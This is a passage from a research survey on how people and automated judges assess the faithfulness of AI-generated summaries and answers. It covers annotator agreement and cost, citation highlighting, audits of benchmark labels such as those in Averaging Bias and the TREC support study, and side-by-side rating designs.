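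Scoring completeness as well as faithfulness can change which system ranks first. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of summarizing financial reports. On one Chinese dataset, the highest faithfulness score went to an old method that copies sentences from the source, although its summaries left out much of the important information.

### Finding different kinds of error

To establish that a detail is invented, a reviewer has to search everywhere in the source that it might appear. Annotators for Krishna and colleagues searched for keywords and their synonyms, and most said they needed to read the whole source first. It helps to know which passage would contain the detail if the source had it. *Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this passage the "expected span". For A5, it is the line about paying refunds to the original card.

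Some invented details are easy to miss because they fill a gap naturally. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a passage about a water polo match breaks off after "scoring on 3", and the answer has the team scoring on "3 of their 5 attempts". In another, the article mentions only "Docter", and the answer adds that he is Pete Docter, Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. Annotators could look up general terms on the internet but not particular people, dates or events, so both answers count as Not Mentioned.

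Swapped names and numbers are hard to notice because the rest of the sentence matches. Reviewers can catch them by checking that there is support for every name, date, number and place, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* requires. Its annotators also had to disregard evidence about a different person or thing with the same name. Dates can be wrong even when the wording is identical. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a web page gave "today's" price for Bank of America shares. The answer repeated the price correctly but dated it August 8, 2024, although the page was timestamped August 1.

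When a claim goes further than its evidence, *Verifiable by Construction* has the judge decide whether it overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there. "You are guaranteed a refund" would overstate "Tickets may be refunded", while the five working days are an addition. Reviewers need to read the text around the quotation to judge overstatement, since a qualification may be in the next sentence, but they may not agree on how far to read. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, the language models that picked out evidence for each claim usually agreed on the central sentences but differed on how much surrounding text to include.

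Splitting an answer into claims can hide errors in how true statements are connected. Suppose an answer says, "A 15 euro fee is deducted because refunds are paid to the original card." Both halves are in the notice, but the causal link isn't. A reviewer who split the sentence in two would approve both parts without checking the link. Zhou and colleagues found errors of this kind in summaries that combine figures from tables with explanations from the text. In one of their source reports, revenue rose by 25.7 million dollars, of which 14.1 million was net interest income and 11.6 million was other income. A summary could get every figure right and still wrongly attribute the whole rise to net interest income. They therefore keep the figure and its explanation together as one claim. An automated judge scores the figure, the explanation and the link between them, and the claim receives the lowest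 of the three scores.

A citation can also lead to a real passage that doesn't support the sentence. In one of Guan's examples, a summary of several news articles about a drug recall included advice that patients consult their doctors. The cited paragraphs did not contain this advice, but another of the articles did. The sentence is faithful to the sources as a whole but has the wrong citation. A reviewer who can see only the cited text will reject it, while one who has all the articles will probably approve it. Chen and colleagues told annotators to ignore wrong reference numbers because users would never see the numbers, so their labels don't cover citation errors.

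If a sentence cites several sources, the reviewer has to read them all. *Affinage* (2026), a project that describes genes from published research, used an automated judge to flag doubtful claims. The judge in effect compared each claim with only the first of its cited abstracts. When people read all the cited abstracts, they found support for almost all of the flagged claims.

### Consistency, accuracy and cost

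The best-known evidence on how finely to divide an answer comes from a three-year-old study by Krishna and colleagues. They compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Some annotators rated each summary as a whole. Others marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks. Each method used three annotators per summary. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 for the whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for the clause-by-clause scores. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order.

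Some of this gain is arithmetic, because averaging many yes-or-no judgements evens out individual slips. Two reviewers who reject different pairs of clauses out of ten will both arrive at 80. The lower spread shows that the scores are steadier, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers agree on which claims are wrong. The whole-summary ratings of the stories also came from an earlier study with different annotators.

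Krishna and colleagues then tested whether reviewers could check only part of a summary. When each annotator judged a random half of the clauses, the scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did (Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, was between 0.78 and 0.89), although the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40 percent. Checking half the clauses is a reasonable way to save work when comparing systems that make many errors, as those of 2023 did, but a poor way to find rare errors. If one clause in a summary is unsupported, a reviewer who checks a random half of the clauses will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues warn of this limit.

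Trained reviewers also make more mistakes than one might expect. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, with feedback on systematic errors. By the end, an individual annotator's label was right about 77 percent of the time. When two annotators agreed, their shared label was right 89 percent of the time. If there were only two labels and the annotators' errors were independent, the second figure would be

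$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 0.92$$

With four labels it would be even higher, because two people who are both wrong would often choose different labels. The observed 89 percent therefore suggests that annotators tended to make the same mistakes, which a second opinion cannot correct.

The material was hard, consisting of questions with retrieved passages that averaged 9,300 characters and ran to 94,000. To find more errors, the team also favoured questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. About 35 percent of the 3,224 answers were unfaithful. Among cases with three independent votes, agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.46.

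Reviewers agreed more often on easier material. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 383 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The annotators used only the retrieved passages and agreed on 95 to 96 percent of statements. Kappa was lower, between 0.60 and 0.75, as often happens when nearly every statement is supported. An automated judge agreed with the annotators on 90 to 93 percent of statements but seldom rejected the same ones they did, and its kappa with them ranged from −0.01 to 0.30.

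Niwa and colleagues report the time and cost of annotation in unusual detail. Three professional annotators each labelled 1,952 claims, reading the question and the full answer and looking through up to ten web pages per claim. The work took 294 hours, or three minutes per annotation, and cost about $7.50 per claim for the three labels. At that rate, an answer with 11 claims takes about 100 minutes and costs over $80. Checking against a single supplied document should usually be cheaper, but these figures help explain why researchers so often check small samples or use automated judges.

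### Who checks the reviewers

An accuracy figure such as 77 percent requires true labels, which in most of these studies also come from people reading the same text. Chen and colleagues wrote the guidelines, trained the annotators and audited their work. The 77 percent therefore probably measures how often annotators reached the verdict the researchers would have reached. If everyone overlooked the same qualification deep in a long passage, the shared mistake would count as a correct label.

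Repeating the review does not necessarily solve this. Niwa and colleagues had two new annotators relabel 50 claims, and both gave the original factuality label to 94 percent of them. But the new annotators received the passage that the first group had relied on, so they could catch a misreading of it but could not find a better passage that the first group had missed. Disagreement with reference labels is just as ambiguous. The students who checked summaries for Ernst and colleagues had an accuracy of around 80 percent against labels from an earlier dataset. Ernst and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors that are hard to detect, but they also note that the annotators of that dataset had agreed only moderately, so in some cases the students may have been right and the labels wrong.

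One way around the problem is to plant errors. Krishna and colleagues took clauses from human-written summaries of the science fiction stories and altered 50 of them, swapping a name or adding a negation, so they knew which clauses were false without asking a reviewer. Annotators judged 93 percent of the altered and unaltered clauses correctly. That is far better than 77 percent, but a swapped name may be easier to spot than the errors models make.

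Chen and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for automated detectors. They measured performance by F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. A fine-tuned model scored 0.996 on a test set with errors deliberately written by a language model, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two sets of naturally occurring errors. Nobody has shown that the gap is as large for people. Still, researchers must choose between planted errors, which are certain to be errors but may be unrealistic, and real errors, whose labels are uncertain.

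### Highlighted passages and precise citations

Pointing reviewers to the relevant passage is an obvious way to speed up a review. Ernst and colleagues had ten crowd workers link sentences in summaries of dialogues and meetings to the source sentences that a reviewer would need. These links also covered summary sentences that were wrong, which ordinary citations do not. Two experts sorted a sample of the wrong sentences by what the source contained. The source contradicted 11 percent of them and had a near match for 36 percent, such as an announcement by the prime minister that the summary attributed to the mayor. For another 36 percent, the source had only a place where the information should have been, and for the remaining 17 percent it had nothing useful to highlight.

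Four research students then judged 76 summary sentences from 30 transcripts. Highlighting the linked sentences cut their time per sentence by 30 percent, from 108 to 76 seconds. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful sentences, rose from 77.9 to 82.05 percent. These highlights were better than a reviewer could normally expect, because the crowd workers who linked the sentences had seen a written explanation of each error. The 30 percent reduction also excludes the time those workers spent. The team also tried highlights chosen by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, with two annotators and 14 documents. The time fell by a similar amount, from 118 to 86 seconds, but accuracy also fell, from 77 to 68 percent.

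Krishna and colleagues had earlier found almost no benefit from highlights. Their annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause without highlights, 48 with automatic ones and 40 with ones the researchers chose by hand. Accuracy was 92 or 93 percent each time. Ernst and colleagues suggest that the highlights in the earlier study were poor. The annotators did complain about the automatic ones, but poor highlights cannot be the whole explanation, because the hand-picked ones made little difference either.

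A likelier reason is that the annotators had learned the documents and knew where to look. They judged many clauses from each story, and hand-picked highlights cut the median time from 116 seconds to 60 on the first five clauses. The students in the later study judged only two or three sentences per document, too few to learn it that well. If this explanation is right, highlights are most useful for checking a short answer against a long source, which is also how most people would use them.

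Precise citations can save even more time. Guan compared three systems that summarize groups of news articles and cite their sources. One cited whole passages, another shorter stretches of text, and Guan's own system tied each citation to a particular claim. Three graduate students judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them. They were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. They averaged 31 seconds per claim with the passage citations, 14 with the shorter ones and 9 with the claim-level ones. Most of the saving came from having less to read. That may also explain the drop from 14 to 9 seconds, since the average citation shrank from 34 to 22 tokens.

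Guan's students needed nine seconds, far less than the three minutes Niwa's annotators needed, partly because the students had a smaller task. They saw only the claim and the cited text, and decided whether the text supported the claim. They could not open the rest of the article, so they could not have noticed a later paragraph that qualified or contradicted the claim. If the cited text were "Tickets may be refunded up to 48 hours before departure", a reviewer could take a few seconds to approve a claim that a promotional ticket is refundable, even if a later paragraph excluded promotional tickets.

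### Labels filled in beforehand

Another way to save time is to have a model label the claims and have people correct the labels. The reviewer then has to notice the model's mistakes, which vary by tool. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had people audit the labels of VeriScore, an automated method that checks claims against web search results. Where the annotators reached a consensus, they confirmed 97 percent of its "supported" labels but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones, so a reviewer who trusted VeriScore would reject many sound claims. The judge in the study by Rehman and colleagues had the opposite problem, and trusting it would lead a reviewer to approve most of the bad claims.

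Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people correct such suggestions. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants had to mark each value as correct or incorrect, and a random half also had to enter the right number whenever they marked one as incorrect. This extra step made them miss more errors but also reject fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others).

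The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82 percent of digit errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that they had to spot by applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A swapped number in a summary resembles the first two types, while an overstated or wrongly joined claim is probably closer to the third.

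A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. People who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Because every participant saw a suggested value, the experiment cannot show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused and how many people would have made with an empty form.

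The finding about extra work applies to the design of review forms. Ding and colleagues required annotators to give evidence and an explanation when they judged a sentence unfaithful, which may have made approval the easier choice. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to highlight a phrase for approvals as well as contradictions. Under their guidelines, the Not Mentioned label takes the least work, because an annotator with nothing to highlight only has to tick a box.

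## Audits of human faithfulness labels

When one box on a form is the easiest to tick, some annotators will tick it wrongly. Several research teams have checked published human labels for mistakes. Rereading everything would cost too much, so they usually have language models judge the same cases, and people review those where the verdicts differ.

### One label for a whole summary

*Averaging Bias* (August 2026) makes the broadest claim of these audits. Many benchmarks give each summary a single label, and their users assume that the annotators followed the all-or-nothing rule. But an annotator who finds nearly all of a long summary correct may form a good general impression and pass it despite one bad sentence.

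To test for this, the researchers used five open-weight language models as judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each judge labelled every sentence separately as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). The researchers then combined the sentence labels by taking either the minimum, which is the all-or-nothing score, or the mean, which is the fraction of sentences supported. The annotators' labels should correlate better with the minimum if the annotators are strict, and with the mean if they go by general impression.

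The summaries came from four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN contains 1,017 news summaries, and AggreFact-Other contains 644 texts, mostly answers to questions. DiverSumm has 563 summaries of longer material such as government reports and meetings. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provided another 20,000 summaries.

The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. With Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On AggreFact-CNN, the two correlations differed by at most about 0.02, while the 95 percent confidence intervals extended 0.07 to 0.10 on either side of each correlation.

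### Noise in the judges

Mistakes by the judges could also make the mean correlate better with the human labels than the minimum does, even if every annotator had been perfectly strict. One false alarm in a five-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only from 1 to 0.8.

*Averaging Bias* works out how much noise this would take. Suppose that a summary has $M$ sentences, that each is faithful with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the judge gets each one wrong with probability $\epsilon$. The judge then labels a sentence faithful with probability $r = p + \epsilon(1-2p)$. Let $Y$ be a strict annotator's label, $A$ the minimum of the judge's labels and $B$ their mean. The two correlations are

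$$\rho(Y,A) = \frac{(p(1-\epsilon))^M - p^M r^M}{\sqrt{p^M(1-p^M)\,r^M(1-r^M)}} \qquad \rho(Y,B) = \frac{p^M(1-p)(1-2\epsilon)}{\sqrt{p^M(1-p^M)\,r(1-r)/M}}$$

If the judge makes no mistakes, $A$ is identical to $Y$ and the minimum does better than the mean. For three-sentence summaries in which 90 percent of sentences are faithful, the minimum scores 0.75 and the mean 0.74 when the judge's error rate is 5 percent. When the error rate is 20 percent, the mean scores higher, at 0.39 to 0.36, even though the annotator is still strict.

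For each benchmark, the researchers used the actual mix of summary lengths to calculate the threshold error rate above which the mean outperforms the minimum. If a judge's error rate is below that threshold and the mean still does at least as well as the minimum, the annotators cannot all have been strict. The threshold was 17.5 percent for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, the model had no threshold below 50 percent, so the test works with any judge that does better than chance.

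To estimate the judges' error rates, the researchers labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves, 492 sentences in all. Every estimate was below its threshold, but several confidence intervals in their table extended above it, although the researchers write that none did. On AggreFact-CNN, the estimates were 12 to 16 percent, and the intervals had upper bounds of 22 to 26 percent, above the threshold for all five judges. On AggreFact-Other, the intervals extended above the threshold for three judges.

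The model behind the thresholds also fits poorly in places. It assumes that a judge is equally likely to pass a bad sentence and to reject a good one, although the prompt instructs judges to reject when in doubt. It also assumes that unfaithful sentences are spread randomly across summaries, but in HaluEval, half the summaries are supposed to be entirely faithful and the other half contain deliberate errors. If every HaluEval summary had four sentences, and each bad summary had exactly one false sentence, the mean would overtake the minimum at an error rate of about 20 percent. The judges' estimated error rates on HaluEval ranged from 10 to 24 percent, so noise might explain the result for some of them, though it is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-32B, which had the lowest rate.

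### Where the labels came from

HaluEval has a more basic problem because no person judged its summaries. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator in a table of benchmarks, and the original paper, by Li and colleagues, confirms this. Li and colleagues took 10,000 news articles with their published summaries and had ChatGPT write false but plausible versions of each summary, then choose the most convincing. They labelled the published summary as faithful and ChatGPT's version as hallucinated. Three people labelled each of 5,000 ChatGPT answers to general requests, with a kappa of 0.81, but *Averaging Bias* uses only the summaries. Its main text counts HaluEval among the benchmarks with human labels, although its appendix explains how Li and colleagues constructed the labels.

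The HaluEval result therefore cannot show a human bias. It is still a useful warning that many of the published summaries contain sentences the articles don't support. Rashkin and colleagues had found the same problem in such summaries.

AggreFact-Other, where the mean also did better for every judge, has human labels, but its text is badly split into sentences. The researchers checked 61 of these sentences and found that 54 percent were fragments or otherwise too unclear to label, which left 28 for estimating the error rates. They also tried the maximum, an absurd rule that passes a text if even one sentence is faithful, and for two of the five judges it correlated with the human labels better than the mean did. Judges that reject meaningless fragments could produce this pattern even if the annotators were strict.

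The labels in AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm come from people, but many are based on particular errors or individual sentences rather than a general impression of the summary. In AggreFact-CNN, only 399 of the 1,017 summaries had a holistic score from 1 to 5. For the rest, annotators marked particular errors, and later researchers turned the marks into a single label. Just over half of DiverSumm's labels come from judgements of individual sentences. A test that used only the holistic scores would be cleaner.

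The researchers argue that small gaps between the mean and the minimum can hide a large bias. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60 percent of the labels came from averaging. The correlations on these two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for or against strict labelling.

### Errors behind the positive labels

The manual check in *Averaging Bias* is easier to interpret. The researchers collected summaries labeled faithful in the benchmark but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. They reviewed the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

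| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Sentences reviewed | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the confirmed errors are obvious. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, when the article said the manager was six games from winning the title. Others are text left over from web pages and reports, including at least three of the five confirmed sentences in DiverSumm. One of these was "This report will be updated as events warrant", which an annotator might sensibly have ignored. The review page hid the judges' labels, but reviewers could tell which sentences the judges had rejected because only those required a verdict.

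The low shares for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm correspond to 15 and 11 summaries. These counts probably underestimate the number of wrong labels, since a summary was counted only if five fairly small models all classified it as unfaithful. Still, they don't suggest that annotators routinely labeled unfaithful summaries as faithful.

The researchers also repeated the test within sentences, on two datasets with human labels for each sentence. A model split each sentence into about five claims, and the five judges labelled the claims. The mean correlated better with the human labels in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. Among sentences that people had called faithful, all five judges rejected at least one claim in 14 percent of cases in one dataset and 10 percent in the other. The researchers reviewed ten of these cases from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from the first and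 five from the second. In one sentence, a resolution passed unanimously, but the source contained only "the ayes have it". This is better evidence than HaluEval because the labels are real human labels. But the researchers did not confirm more than half of the objections they reviewed, and without a measured error rate for single claims, noise could again explain the mean's higher correlation.

Genuine errors can also come from missing unsupported sentences rather than from averaging. If an annotator applies the strict rule but notices each unsupported sentence only half the time, she will pass a summary with one such sentence half the time and a summary with three one time in eight. Her labels would then follow the share of supported sentences much as an averaging annotator's would. Reminding annotators of the rule would help only those who average, but asking for a separate verdict on each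 sentence could help both.

Whatever the cause, such labels are a poor standard for choosing an automated judge. If annotators pass summaries with a single error, a judge that does the same will agree with them more often than one that catches the error.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

Annotators also reject some statements that the source supports. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found many such cases in an audit of 14 benchmarks, some of which are also used in AggreFact. They sampled 1,749 statements, each with a document, and had four language models judge whether the document supported the statement. When a model disagreed with the human label, three automated judges assessed its explanation. If all three approved, two of the researchers spent about four minutes reviewing the case.

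This left 344 cases for people to inspect. The human label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the remaining 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Missing or indirect information in the document was the most common cause of ambiguity (38 percent), followed by wording with more than one meaning (30 percent). The two reviewers agreed on only 52 percent of cases at first, and the team then rechecked many of the disagreements. When Ding and colleagues later used a version of this method on their own labels, they noted that disagreement with a model is not enough to tell whether a label is wrong or the case is ambiguous.

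Most of the corrections made the labels more lenient. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of supported statements rose from 47 to 62, while unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21. *Averaging Bias* looked for errors only among positive labels, so it could not have found labels that were too strict. The way researchers converted scores into labels may partly explain the strictness. For the 399 summaries with holistic scores, a score of 4 out of 5 from a single annotator was enough to make the label "inconsistent".

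The corrections changed the ranking of automated judges. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had selected the cases from this comparison, but the method probably still favours models that resemble those four, because reviewers never examine a wrong human label that all four accept. The reviewers also read explanations that three automated judges had already approved, which may have made the models' verdicts unduly persuasive.

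About 16 percent of the sample was mislabeled or ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had first removed over 40 percent of statements, mainly for being unclear on their own, and had balanced the sample between supported and unsupported statements. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 cases.

### Judges that apply a different standard

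A judge can also disagree with a sound label because it was told to assess something different. In an October 2026 study by Valjakka and colleagues, the human labels were for factual correctness. GPT-5.4 judged the same answers, written by the small model Mistral-7B, under two prompts. Its kappa with the human labels was only 0.02 when the prompt required support from the reference answer, and 0.62 when the prompt concerned factual correctness.

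With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human annotator on 144 of the 300 Mistral answers, each time flagging an answer the annotator had accepted. An auditor who treated GPT-5.4's labels as correct would have counted all 144 as annotator errors, even though the annotator had followed the guidelines.

The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have helped by itself, so Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a strict prompt with the same structure and a factual prompt cut to a few lines. Adding structure to the strict prompt brought no detectable gain and shortening the factual prompt did no harm, so the standard itself made the difference. A clear standard was not enough for every model, since Llama-3-8B still missed 117 of the roughly 150 hallucinated answers by Mistral-7B when given the factual prompt.

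This matters for *Averaging Bias* too, because its judges all had the same strict prompt, while the human labels came from more than a dozen projects with their own guidelines. Some of the flagged summaries may have been acceptable under the guidelines the annotators followed.

### Labelling from scratch or editing a model's labels

Seo and colleagues' reviewers decided whether a model's reasoning was right. It is fairer to use an independent reviewer who sees neither the human's verdict nor the model's. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used such a reviewer when they compared people with GPT-4o in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, and the US standards agency NIST provides trained annotators for it. The annotators read sentences from 45 systems' answers, each with the first passage it cited, and judged whether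 the passage gave full, partial or no support.

For 22 topics, the annotators worked from scratch and matched GPT-4o on 56 percent of 6,742 pairs. For another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and they matched it on 72 percent of 4,165 pairs. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with editing. Because the topics differed, the increase may not be entirely due to editing. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the edited labels were better, since a suggested label can help careful annotators but mislead careless ones.

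People were stricter than GPT-4o. When they labeled pairs from scratch, they found no support in 35 percent of them, while GPT-4o found none in 18 percent and chose "partial support" more often.

An independent reviewer then labelled 537 pairs on which the annotator and GPT-4o had disagreed. On the pairs labelled from scratch, the reviewer matched GPT-4o 51 percent of the time (kappa 0.29) and the annotator 31 percent (kappa −0.03). On the edited pairs, the reviewer matched GPT-4o 52 percent of the time (kappa 0.27) and the annotator 37 percent (kappa 0.07). The kappas are low partly because the sample excludes every pair on which the annotator and GPT-4o agreed.

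Thakur and colleagues give examples that help explain the result. One answer called Taylor Swift's relationship with Joe Jonas age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gave both ages and also described the relationship as age-appropriate, but the annotator chose "no support". In other cases, annotators seem to have relied on what they already knew. One marked a sentence about Harry Styles as fully supported, although the passage did not contain the information. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or marked a sentence as partially supported when the passage only shared its theme.

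The evidence that annotators missed supporting text is convincing, but the reviewer's preference for GPT-4o is harder to interpret. The reviewer chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, far more often than "no support". GPT-4o usually gave the higher of the two labels, so a lenient reviewer would agree with it more often even if neither label was better justified. Thakur and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-405B label the disputed pairs, and its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for the pairs labelled from scratch. Two models can share the same weaknesses, so their agreement adds little evidence that the annotators were wrong.

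### Scores near the top of the scale

Agreement can be low even when no one has made a serious mistake. In Hussain and Nielbo's Danish encyclopedia study, for example, faithfulness scores averaged 4.78 out of 5 and had an alpha of 0.01. The same three annotators had an alpha of 0.50 for whether the answer addressed the question and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved passages. Scores on those two criteria were more spread out, averaging about 4.2.

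For example, suppose that three annotators each give 20 of the 100 answers a score of 4 and the other 80 a score of 5. If they choose the 20 independently, any two annotators give the same score to about 68 percent of the answers and never differ by more than a point. Chance alone would produce the same rate of agreement, so alpha is about zero.

The real deductions were probably not random, since the averaged scores tracked the automated judge's. One annotator may have been consistently a little harsher than the others, which lowers alpha but doesn't change the order of the averages.

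High human scores can also make an automated judge look more accurate than it is. On a five-point scale, the judge's faithfulness scores differed from the human averages by 0.18 points on average, while a judge that gave every answer a 5 would have differed by 0.22.

### What agreement with a judge establishes

Agreement between judges is most reassuring when the aim is to rank systems. In the TREC study, GPT-4o and the annotators ranked the 45 systems similarly (Kendall's tau was above 0.79), although they often disagreed about individual sentences. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports a similar pattern between models. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge changed the faithfulness scores but not the order of the main system designs, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of only 0.35 on 220 individual examples. Mistakes on single examples largely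 cancel out in a system's average, unless the judge's errors systematically favor some systems.

An annotator and a judge can overlook the same thing, so their agreement on a single answer is weaker evidence than it seems. These audits would seldom reveal such shared errors, because Thakur and colleagues did not recheck the pairs on which the annotator and GPT-4o agreed, and *Averaging Bias* reviewed positive labels only when all five judges objected. Having someone who has seen neither verdict review a random sample of agreed cases would give a better estimate of how many errors people and models share.

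Disagreement between an annotator and a judge shows only that the case needs another look. The annotator may have missed a line in the passage, as with the two 19-year-olds, or the judge may be applying a stricter standard, as GPT-5.4 did. If the wording is ambiguous, both verdicts may be reasonable. A reviewer can usually tell which explanation applies by reading the source and the guidelines, but a kappa score doesn't distinguish them.

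An overall agreement rate can also hide false approvals, as it did for one of the GPT-4o prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tried. Anyone relying on a judge to catch unsupported claims needs to know how often it rejects answers that careful reviewers found unfaithful.

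## Side-by-side ratings of grounding and instruction adherence

Annotators who check answers one at a time can disagree because they have different ideas of how much support is enough. If they compare two answers to the same request, they only have to agree on which one does better. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to judge writing style, citing earlier evidence that people compare more reliably than they score. But evaluators then have to weigh every difference between the answers.

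### Setting up the comparison

In a sound study of grounding, the evaluator sees the request, the source and two answers in random order, with no model names. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, three senior scholars compared answers to 150 questions about Islamic ethics, theology and law in this way, but without a source document.

Even with the models' names hidden, an attentive scholar could probably have guessed which model wrote which answer, because the baseline model's answers averaged 152 words and those of a version trained on expert-written answers averaged 340. The longer the trained model's answer was compared with the baseline's, the more likely it was to win (a correlation of 0.355). The guidelines asked for completeness and careful reasoning, which take more words, so the researchers could not tell how much of the preference was for length itself.

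The scholars had no source, so they judged factual correctness from their own expertise. That suits their questions, but measuring grounding requires putting the source on the screen and giving the evaluator time to read it. The six annotators in *PADMÉ*, who compared customer-service conversations, could open the company's policy with a click. They were told that they would not need it for most pairs and that about a minute per pair should be enough. This is reasonable for judging friendliness, but an evaluator who never opens the railway's notice cannot know that the delivery time isn't in it.

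*PADMÉ* also grouped the pairs by criterion, so that annotators could keep one definition in mind. Under "task resolution", for example, a correct refusal counted as a success. The researchers had told the agent to do better on the criterion in one conversation than in the other, so each pair had an intended winner. A majority of three annotators chose the intended winner in 45 of 50 pairs for friendliness, 34 of 50 for task resolution and 31 of 50 for clarity. Some of the misses probably occurred because the agent did not always behave as instructed.

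Researchers who study instruction adherence can choose pairs where it is clearer which answer should win. LLMBar, an earlier test set that *PADMÉ* describes, has 419 hand-curated pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it. For the ticket answers, researchers might ask raters which one has fewer or less serious unsupported claims, and then which one follows the instructions more closely. B wins on both because A goes beyond the notice, which was the only source the task allowed. A would probably win on completeness because it includes the fee.

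### Ties, confidence and strength of preference

Evaluators need a way to record that they see no real difference between two answers. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, included a tie option, which accounted for most of their annotators' disagreements. They mainly studied automated judges, but six volunteers also compared 120 pairs of answers for general quality. For each of 20 prompts, the researchers arranged six models' answers in a circle and paired each answer with its two neighbours, which produced six pairs instead of the fifteen needed to compare every answer with every other.

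The agreement figures exclude one volunteer who agreed less with the rest. The other five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63 percent of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68.

Both scores are somewhat flattering. Casu and colleagues coded each verdict as the name of the preferred model. With six models in the study, the formula assumes that two people would seldom name the same one by chance, but on any given pair they had only two to choose from. The volunteers declared ties on 23 percent of items and seem to have given matching verdicts about 56 percent of the time. If the options are instead the first answer, the second answer and a tie, chance agreement is

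$$p_e \approx 0.23^2 + 2 \times 0.385^2 \approx 0.35$$

and the corrected agreement is $(0.56 - 0.35)/(1 - 0.35)$, or about 0.32. The kappa of 0.68 falls to roughly 0.5 on the same reasoning. The volunteers still agreed more often about the winner than about whether there was one, but part of the reason is that people tend to pick a winner when the difference is easy to see.

Casu and colleagues did not collect reasons for the ratings because they felt that writing one for every pair was too much to ask of unpaid volunteers. They acknowledge that reasons would have shown how close two answers had to be for each volunteer to call a tie.

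*PADMÉ* avoids the problem by requiring annotators to choose one conversation and report how certain they are. Alpha was 0.35 overall, 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain, and 0.27 on the other 109. Even when two annotators were both certain about a pair, they chose the same conversation only 68 to 85 percent of the time, depending on which two annotators were compared.

Confidence is also different from strength of preference. An evaluator can be certain that B is slightly better, or only suspect that B is much better. To find out how much the unsupported delivery time matters, researchers have to ask how much better the preferred answer is, because a confidence rating doesn't measure that.

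### Three ways to combine criteria

Judging each criterion separately produces several verdicts per pair, but a leaderboard or training run usually needs a single one. Researchers can ask for an overall choice, which lets the evaluator decide how to weight the criteria. They can set a minimum that an answer must meet before its other qualities count. Or they can rank the criteria, so that a lower one matters only when the answers tie on those above it.

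FACTS Grounding uses a gate. It scores each answer separately instead of comparing pairs, but the same rule can decide a pair. If $E$ is 1 for an answer that meets the request and 0 for one that doesn't, the score is

$$S = E \times F_{\text{all}}$$

where $F_{\text{all}}$ is the all-or-nothing score for support. A full and helpful answer with one unsupported claim therefore gets 0, just as an evasive one does.

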